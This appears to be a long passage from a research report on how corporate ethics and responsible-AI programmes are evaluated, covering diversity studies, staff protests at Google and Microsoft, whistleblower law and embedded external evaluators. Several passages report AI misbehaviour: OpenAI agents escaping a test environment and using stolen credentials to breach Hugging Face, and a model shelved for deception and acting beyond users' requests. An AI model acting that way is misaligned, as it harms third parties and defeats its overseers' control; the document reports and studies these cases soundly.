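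Kaptein's order may be compatible with the diversity research, although the two seem to conflict because Kaptein puts training near the beginning and gives the responsible person only an indirect role. Much misconduct breaks a rule, such as a ban on accepting suppliers' gifts, and telling people the rule might be enough to stop some of it. But a firm's managers can remain 81% white and male without any individual breaking a rule, so somebody has to look at the whole pattern. The responsible person's role may also be indirect because an officer works by making sure the training and audits happen, which resembles what Kalev and colleagues found. AI ethics includes both rule-breaking, such as training a model on customer recordings without permission, and problems that break no rule, such as leaving older people out of the recordings.

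In the 1990s Weaver, Treviño and Cochran surveyed the 1,000 largest industrial and service companies in the United States, and 254 replied. Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics* reports that 98% of these firms had some kind of ethics code, but that most were only "going through the motions". *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, the researchers' own paper, concludes that the vast majority had committed to the cheaper and possibly more symbolic side of ethics work. Firms that were proud of their programmes probably replied more readily, which would make the survey overstate large companies' commitment to ethics.

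In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), the same team distinguishes programmes that are integrated into ordinary work from those easily decoupled from it. For example, a manager can ignore a code in the staff handbook much more easily than an appraisal that affects their bonus. Survey answers and archival records generally supported the team's expectation that outside pressure encourages easily decoupled programmes, while commitment from top managers can encourage both kinds.

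This qualifies the case of the property company, which changed its conduct when a large customer threatened to leave. That customer could see whether the company had changed. A company will produce an ethics programme if a regulator asks for evidence of one, but whether the programme reaches the product team depends more on the executives. Executives may also adopt a programme that is separate from product work, since a chief executive who sincerely cares about ethics can still think that a speech and a code are enough.

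### The person, the issue and the organisation

Individual reflection is meant to change a person, while a responsible-AI programme is meant to change the organisation. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on how unethical choices related to the person, the organisation and the issue at hand. None of the three accounted for unethical choices alone. People who found it acceptable to manipulate others, or who thought moral rules were relative, made more unethical choices. People made fewer when the harm was serious, likely and close to them. Unethical choices were more common in organisations where everyone looked out for themselves, and less common in those with a stronger ethical culture.

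After the researchers accounted for other features of the organisation, merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them. This was the most practical finding, and it agrees with the experiment on the ACM's code.

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's findings on the issue itself suggest why AI harms are hard to take seriously. A product's victims are usually far away, and the harm is uncertain and may be spread thinly over many people. The findings suggest that engineers will care less in such cases, even if they are decent people working for a decent company. This may also be why the surprising stories that Nahar and colleagues wrote worked better than ordinary ones. A story about one trapped employee makes the harm feel closer than a category on a template does.

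Several factors were more strongly linked to people's actual behaviour than to their stated intentions. The researchers take this as a sign that some unethical choices are impulsive rather than calculated. If so, an exercise that improves people's reasoning will address only part of the problem. A rule built into the release system would still work on someone who acts without reasoning.

### Do better-run firms choose better programmes?

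A firm that sets up a diversity committee may already be improving, in which case researchers may credit the committee with changes that managers would have made without it. This is a selection effect at the level of the firm. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes the effect of stable differences between workplaces, such as a long tradition of fair treatment, but it cannot remove the effect of a change in managers' attitudes that happens at the same time as the committee is set up.

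Kalev and colleagues checked whether something else, such as a new chief executive or a looming lawsuit, had prompted both the programme and the promotions. If so, the figures would probably have begun to change before the programme started, but adding markers for the two and three years before adoption barely changed the results. The results also held when the researchers analysed only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point. Firms that adopted a programme early, and were presumably the keenest, did no better with it than firms that adopted it late.

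None of these checks would rule out a case in which a new chief executive sets up a committee in her first month and then starts promoting women herself. Selection could also explain part of the ranking. A firm that wants to be seen doing something might well choose training, whereas a committee takes up managers' time, so firms with committees may on average be more serious. The table therefore doesn't establish that a new committee will raise anyone's odds by 19%.

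The disappointing result for training is harder to explain away. Firms that start training their managers have usually become at least slightly more concerned about diversity, which should make training look more effective than it is, yet it still looks ineffective. The main exception would be firms that introduce training because they are in trouble. Kalev and Dobbin therefore repeated their analysis without firms that had adopted training within five years of a discrimination lawsuit, and found the same pattern. The ethics studies are more vulnerable to bias from differences between firms. Kaptein compared organisations with one another, so a well-run firm with a full programme and honest staff would make the programme look effective even if the programme had not made them honest.

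### From promotions to products

Diversity researchers could judge programmes because the government required every workplace to report the same categories each year. Affirmative action officers could use the same figures to show department heads that their departments were falling behind. AI companies file no comparable reports on the harm their products do, and their ethics workers often lack an agreed fairness target. An AI ethics committee might therefore lack the kind of measure that made diversity committees useful. In a narrow case a company can produce such a measure itself, as the pharmacy company could by counting failed orders by age.

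The diversity programmes also had enforceable law behind them. After a workplace faced a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose for all three groups, by about 15% for white women, close to the committees' 19%. Gains for white women and black men followed federal reviews of contractors. Holding a federal contract, which made an employer subject to affirmative action rules, did not alone bring gains for any of the three groups. If AI rules work similarly, inspections and lawsuits will matter more than the duty to have a programme. Companies that face neither inspections nor lawsuits might get less from a committee than the firms in the table did.

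Promotions also differ from the decisions that ethics workshops address. A firm fills management jobs every year whatever happens, and choosing a different qualified candidate need not cost it anything. Product decisions vary more, often come up only once, and can lead to a late launch or a cancelled feature. A committee that only monitors and advises may be enough to change who gets promoted, but addressing the pharmacy engineer's concern would require someone who can spend money or move a date. Women passed over for promotion work at the firm and can complain, sue or join the committee, while older callers will probably never hear that the company held a meeting about them.

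The diversity results are weak evidence about whether training helps people notice problems, the first of the five steps. By the 1970s employers hardly needed a course to learn that their managers were mostly white men, since they reported it to the government every year. Many AI harms, however, are still unknown to the people building the system, so the diversity results should not discourage a company from using good exercises to find them. For example, a committee in charge of the pharmacy line could not have monitored the failure rate for older callers until somebody had thought to consider that group.

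## Cases in which staff objections met a company decision

Leaked letters, news reports and resignation notes make it possible to trace objections in a few disputes at large AI companies from the employees who raised them to the executives who ruled on them. Statistics on hundreds of firms cannot do this, though they can show which programmes tend to precede a change. The employees in these disputes had already noticed a problem and spoken up, so the cases are mostly evidence about whether the company then changed its decision and how long the change lasted.

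### Project Maven

In 2017 Google took an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, objecting employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". According to the Software Ethics Casebook, they asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

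Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed the petition and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported that these were the first known mass resignations at the company over a business decision. One of those who resigned complained about how it was treating employees' concerns. More than 1,000 researchers elsewhere signed an open letter, which Casilli (2018) describes in *An open letter to tell Google to commit* as a petition in solidarity with the employees.

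On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that there would "be no follow-on" to the Pentagon contract (The Washington Times, 2018). She also said that the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, 2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. But The Intercept (2018) reported that work on the existing contract would continue until March 2019, and that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but said it would still work with the military.

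The employees therefore got weaker versions of both their demands. Letting a contract expire is also one of the smallest concessions a company can make. The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including the data company Palantir.

Google's AI principles may have influenced a later decision. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive. If they were, the staff protest had led to the last of the five steps, a changed routine, because Google applied a rule to a new case without needing another petition.

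Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, as AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) compares the two versions. Google had ruled out certain technologies altogether, but now promised "due diligence" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and accepted principles of international law. By deleting the pledge instead of keeping and ignoring it, as critics usually worry companies will do, Google removed a sentence that employees could have quoted to their managers.

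### The same protest eight years later

In April 2026 Google staff learned from a leak that the company was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, according to the reporter Beatrice Nolan in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google signed anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Under the agreement, the Pentagon should not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits.

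Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to stop a government contract by persuading senior people, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026). In his spare time he wrote a framework of limits for such contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He gathered support before a lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and tried to enlist prominent researchers outside the company. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival, in its dispute with the Pentagon, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. But by Turner's account, nobody evaluated his framework, and Google signed the contract quietly.

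Turner did much of what Dutton and Ashford's research on selling issues to executives would suggest, with no visible effect. His account is one-sided, and he anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms even if Google had adopted them.

Several people left, but their departures did not lead Google to withdraw from the contract. A Google director who resigned in June said that management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human" (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash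 Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had left DeepMind or were leaving.

Beatrice Nolan's sources give several reasons why a method that worked in 2018 failed in 2026. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told her that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some employees did not know about the letter.

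Google's position in the market had changed too. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that eight companies were part of the classified-network agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May. Anthropic had refused the "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. Google therefore had more to lose by giving in to staff, and less to lose by ignoring them, than before. Two cases are too few to tell which change mattered most.

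OpenAI's own Pentagon contract, signed a little earlier, had a different outcome. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's contained no such guarantee. OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses may weaken that guarantee. The company kept the Pentagon as a customer and offered its critics better terms, which is roughly what Selznick's work on co-optation predicts when some of the critics are paying customers.

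### A team dissolved at Microsoft

Most of the protesters at Google had jobs outside ethics, whereas Microsoft employed an ethics and society team to bring such concerns into product work from the start. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team also created Judgment Call, the workshop game that Seo and colleagues later ran with language-model agents.

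A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced the team to about seven people. An executive told staff that pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was very high. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined because the pressure would remain the same. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

Schiffer and Newton followed one of the team's concerns through to a product, Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team had warned in a memo that the tool could damage artists' livelihoods by imitating their styles. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace that would show an artist's own work to people who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said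 it had modified the tool to address the concerns in the memo. Both accounts may be true if the company made some other change.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said it had been adding people who work on responsible AI, so the layoffs don't show that it had given up on the subject. But it lost people who had worked directly with designers, although their team's game is still in use. A team of seven has much less leverage than 4,000 petitioners, because its influence lasts only as long as executives want its advice.

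### When executives sign the petition

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Shortly afterwards, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. The statement explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It eventually had 1,171 signatures.

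Some of the petition's signatories ran the companies in question. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists Anthropic's chief executive and leading OpenAI researchers among them, and quotes both companies' messages of support. Meta's chief scientist signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day. Some critics suspected that companies that once led had fallen behind and were trying to change the rules through regulation.

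This petition differs from the Maven letter because employees were asking the government to make a decision that their own employers felt unable to make. In the pharmacy example, the equivalent would be for the engineer and her manager to agree to delay the launch, then ask the regulator to make every rival wait too. Such a request might be the only one that could succeed when competition is the obstacle, but it gives the companies a reason to carry on until the government acts.

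In September an Anthropic researcher said publicly that he feared AI could escape human control, and members of Congress called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). That same week Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slowing down for even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports. Amodei had already signed the July statement, so he may not have needed the researcher to persuade him.

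By the autumn, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

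OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. The article doesn't establish that employees' doubts caused either change. Keeping the strongest models for internal use only, an option under debate, would remove the immediate objection about release. It would leave other risks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

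### A model that missed the standard

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), an ability close to the behaviour that stopped its release.

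The company made this decision without any publicly known petition or resignation. When staff protest, a company that goes ahead may lose staff or customers or be embarrassed, and executives weigh that against the harm of stopping. The result depends on conditions at the time, which is why two similar letters to Google could end so differently. With a release standard, the company decides beforehand which test results will stop a launch. Staff can then argue about whether the model passed without having to persuade anyone that deception matters. The pharmacy company could do the same by setting a maximum share of failed orders for callers over 70 before the sales department promises anyone a date.

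A release standard has weaknesses too. OpenAI writes its own, and could loosen it as easily as Google edited its principles. Waiting was also fairly easy for OpenAI, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company delayed the product line by weeks rather than losing it. If the successor was safer, the standard worked as it should, but the case does not show what OpenAI would do if no model could pass for a year.

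Standards also cover only what somebody has thought to measure. A test for deception doesn't show whether a company should sell a well-behaved model to an army. Neither Liguori's objection nor the artists' livelihoods in the Microsoft memo could have come up as a failed test unless somebody had first argued that they should count.

Standards can also follow protest. Google's employees protested in 2018, the company wrote principles, and executives cited those principles when they withdrew from the cloud contract a few months later. Arguments among OpenAI's staff quite possibly shaped the standard that Astra failed, though nothing in the public record shows this.

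### Protection for people who speak outside

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

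Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Balesni had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives. According to the letter, Wang had already asked the company to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there, which she reported within minutes. The letter also credits her with coining the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI employees had endorsed by signing the July petition.

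OpenAI has not explained the dismissals in detail, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were retaliation. Even if they were not, colleagues who believe that conduct their managers recently accepted can now get them fired will be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator, including when the company wants them to be frank. The three also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety assessors work inside the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations, including METR, but Altman had made the promise before the firings.

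SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report dangers if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The law defines catastrophic risks narrowly, as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

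The company may not punish an employee for making a protected report or enforce a contract that forbids one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. The requirement to give updates is unusual and useful, because ethics workers often describe being met with silence.

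Most of the people in this section would still get little help from SB 53. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Turner and Liguori objected to contracts that their employer considered lawful, and assessing catastrophic risk was not Liguori's job. The pharmacy engineer's concern, that older callers could not order their pills, does not meet the act's definition of a catastrophe. The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further in that it can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed or when the public is in imminent danger, but only for breaches of certain EU laws.

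Contracts can affect whether staff speak out as much as statutes do. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this practice after the news site Vox exposed it. OpenAI now has a Raising Concerns Policy, but a company policy gives employees weaker legal protection than a law does.

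### Cases that never become public

These disputes became public because many people signed something, somebody resigned, or somebody leaked information. An engineer who privately persuades her manager to drop a feature leaves no public record, and neither does one who is told that her concern is out of scope and lets it go. Both outcomes are probably far more common than open letters, and nobody knows which of the two happens more often.

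One case suggests that the public record is incomplete. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to report how staff made Greg Brockman, one of the company's most powerful people, retreat. Without those messages, the public would not have known about this success for employees at one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The press also favours subjects such as military contracts and the end of humanity over ones such as missing recordings of older callers.

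It is also hard to separate the influence of staff from that of outsiders. In 2018, Google's managers faced objections from nearly 4,000 employees and 1,000 outside researchers, along with heavy press coverage, within a few weeks. At OpenAI in 2026, employees and boycotting customers objected to the same contract. The 2026 protest at Google drew less outside scrutiny and failed, which might suggest that staff need public support, but it also had fewer signatures and took place after layoffs and under a different government. A cleaner comparison would need cases in which employees objected strongly and no outsider heard about it, but such cases are missing from the public record.

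## How responsible-AI programmes have been evaluated

Outside researchers have mostly had to ask practitioners how responsible-AI programmes are going. Few of the concerns that employees raise reach newspapers. Companies could track the rest through their own records of workshop attendance, team notes and delayed launches, but they rarely publish this information.

### What practitioners report

In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, covering work published up to August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews, surveys and workshops suit questions about what practitioners know and what gets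 in their way, but they reveal a change to a product only if a participant remembers and mentions it.

The review found clear improvement in three areas, starting with awareness. Until about 2022, researchers often met developers who thought fairness and transparency had nothing to do with their work, whereas participants in more recent studies usually say they matter. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, studied some years apart. The best exception is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

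The second improvement is that responsible AI has become part of people's jobs. In the early studies, enthusiasts tested for bias in their spare moments, sometimes after what one study called "water cooler conversations". Studies since 2023 describe engineers, designers and policy analysts employed to work on responsible AI, and teams that routinely test for fairness. At some companies, good documentation counts towards a person's performance targets. Donig's finding that ethicists' share of responsible-AI jobs has fallen sharply is compatible with this change, since many of the new posts concern compliance.

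Third, practitioners use more tools. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of fairness toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn until a researcher showed them one. Many now use them and adapt them to their own products, though not always well. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked the ones that seemed to show their model was fair. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge or training.

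More than 120 papers, from the earliest to the latest, also report that companies do not give responsible AI priority over other AI development. Specialists must fit their tests into the product team's existing timetable, so their checks are superficial. Some of their colleagues avoid the work because other projects have more staff and money. Start-ups do worse than large companies.

The 120 is a count of papers that mention the problem, not a measure of how bad it is, and people in most specialties would probably say that management neglects them. But the complaint has persisted while awareness, roles and tools have all improved. If lack of awareness had been the main obstacle, some of the trouble with priorities should have eased by now.

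Deng and colleagues also define awareness in this review as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, which is a weaker condition than noticing a problem, the first of the five steps. A data scientist can sincerely agree that responsible AI matters and still see nothing wrong with her own model, as most of the data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed did.

The review has gaps that limit how far it applies today. Most of the studies it covers deal with older predictive systems, few cover the companies that build the most capable models, and only nine include participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they have a good view of industry practice, but their employer has a stake in the subject. They think researchers have documented the obstacles well enough and should now build remedies and test them in working companies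 over long periods.

### Easy to use, or effective?

Researchers have tested many responsible-AI tools, but usually to find out whether people can use them. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, started from a list of 243 tools and chose 27 for variety, including software, workshop guides and documentation templates. They read the 37 publications that discussed how these tools performed.

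Only four of the 37 dealt directly with effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool produces the change it is meant to produce. Two reported the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third claimed that its workshop guide affected society by helping people explore ethical questions. The fourth observed that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

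Ease of use can conflict with a tool's purpose, although Berman and colleagues accept that nobody will adopt a tool they cannot use. Designers often promise that a tool will fit into a team's existing routine with little extra effort, but the team needs the tool because that routine lets harm through. The engineers in the invented pharmacy case would probably give high marks to a three-minute checklist that never raised anything awkward.

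Evaluators also tended to observe one person using a tool alone, which leaves out the people who might reject that person's decisions. In one study, the researchers gave each participant a colleague's analysis to review and told them to act as the team's decision-maker. This kept the experiment manageable by excluding managers, budget limits and disagreement within the team.

The search for tools ended in December 2022, so the sample leaves out later evaluations such as that of Farsight. Companies may also have run better tests without publishing the results. Berman and colleagues therefore count only published evidence, from which someone choosing a tool would have learned very little about whether any of the 27 worked.

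They propose writing down a theory of change for each tool and testing every link. One such theory is that if a dataset's creators record its relevant features, and engineers read that record before choosing the data, engineers will use the data only where it is suitable. In the pharmacy case, the supplier would have to list the speakers' ages, and somebody would have to read the list before paying for the recordings. Writing this out also shows that the theory omits a condition, which is that the company needs a better set of recordings to choose instead.

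### Tools that stop short of the obstacles

Even a well-tested tool may address the wrong obstacle. *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 conference paper by Ruster, draws four obstacles from earlier research: engineers treat technology as neutral, those who see a problem lack the power to act, work divided into modules leaves nobody responsible for the whole, and the organisation's culture rewards other things.

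Ruster then sorts these obstacles using Nabavi and Browne's framework of four places to intervene in a system. From shallowest to deepest, these are a model's parameters, the process of building it, the pathway (the rules, incentives and flows of information around the work), and the purpose the work serves. The obstacles occur at all four levels, but technical methods such as bias toolkits and checklists address only the first two. For example, a team could use a toolkit to measure how often the pharmacy line misunderstands older callers, but the toolkit would not change who decides the launch date.

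The mapping is based on Ruster's reading of the literature and includes no new data. Ruster makes a good case that technical tools do not address important obstacles, but does not show that the alternatives work any better, such as independent ethics boards that serve many teams or contracts that require decent pay for data labellers. The mapping quotes a 2021 paper by Morley and colleagues that found "little evidence" that the available tools make algorithmic systems easier to govern, and evidence for the alternatives is at least as scarce.

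The level a tool belongs to also depends on how a company uses it. If the pharmacy company refuses to launch until fewer than one in twenty older callers' orders fail, an ordinary error test becomes part of the rules and incentives. Few companies seem to have gone that far. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and concluded that "extensive operationalization remains rare" (quoted in Ruster).

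### What the usual measures can show

Companies and their critics judge responsible-AI programmes by a few measures, most of which record something real. The table sorts these measures by the step they reach.

| Measure | What it records | Step it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Who took part | None |
| Satisfaction | How participants felt afterwards | None, or noticing if the form asks what they found |
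| Tool adoption | How many teams use a tool | Noticing, or a changed routine if every team must use it |
| Maturity score | Which policies, roles and processes exist | A changed routine, often only on paper |
| Transparency report | What a company discloses about its own work | A changed decision or product, on the company's word |
| Outside rating | Public documents and the company's answers to questions | Mostly routines |

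None of the six normally records whether an employee who raised a concern got an answer, although a company could find this out cheaply. The monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires should produce such records for the most extreme risks.

Maturity models, which come from software engineering, rate an organisation on a scale that typically runs from improvised efforts by a few individuals to procedures that cover every project. Berman and colleagues see value in these models because they draw attention to culture and incentives, which may matter as much as an engineer's skill with a tool. But an organisation usually raises its score by adding policies, roles and procedures, and it can score highly without having changed any product. Bromley and Powell would recognise this as a gap between means and ends. Finding out whether high-scoring companies do less harm would require measuring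 the harm separately.

Transparency reports get closer to decisions and products, but the company chooses the wording. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may well have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

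Outside review can improve such a document. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the risk of models automating AI research. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the second. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had access to five passages withheld from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, none of which were available to readers of the published report. The review led to a more careful account of the risk, which is useful, though a company can improve its account of a risk without changing what it does.

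Outside ratings also rely on company disclosures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent them a questionnaire. OpenAI replied that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early versions of its o3 model before launch. Outsiders can confirm this with the testers, but will find it much harder to learn what OpenAI did with the results.

### Assessors with a desk in the building

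OpenAI's answer described the usual arrangement, in which outsiders test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests come too late. Testing a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company behind the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

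In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave assessors inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and set out conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto over them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

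Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the first report. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

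METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers must take much of the conclusion on trust, but unlike readers of a company's own report, they know roughly how much.

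In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. That month the company also published principles for assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

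Each organisation has a limited assignment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site judging how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

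Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Under the conditions he quotes for two reports that Apollo will publish, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

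The most important condition for ethics work is that Apollo cannot publish anything based on what employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that she had reported a problem and her manager had told her to drop it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as a written message. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against rumour, but much of what is known about the second and third steps, speaking up and a changed decision, comes from this kind of testimony. Employees may also be wary of talking after the October firings.

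The assignments concern models, tests and monitors, so these assessors will not normally learn whether a workshop or checklist changed anything. But they have the kind of access needed to study that question.

### An illustrative trial

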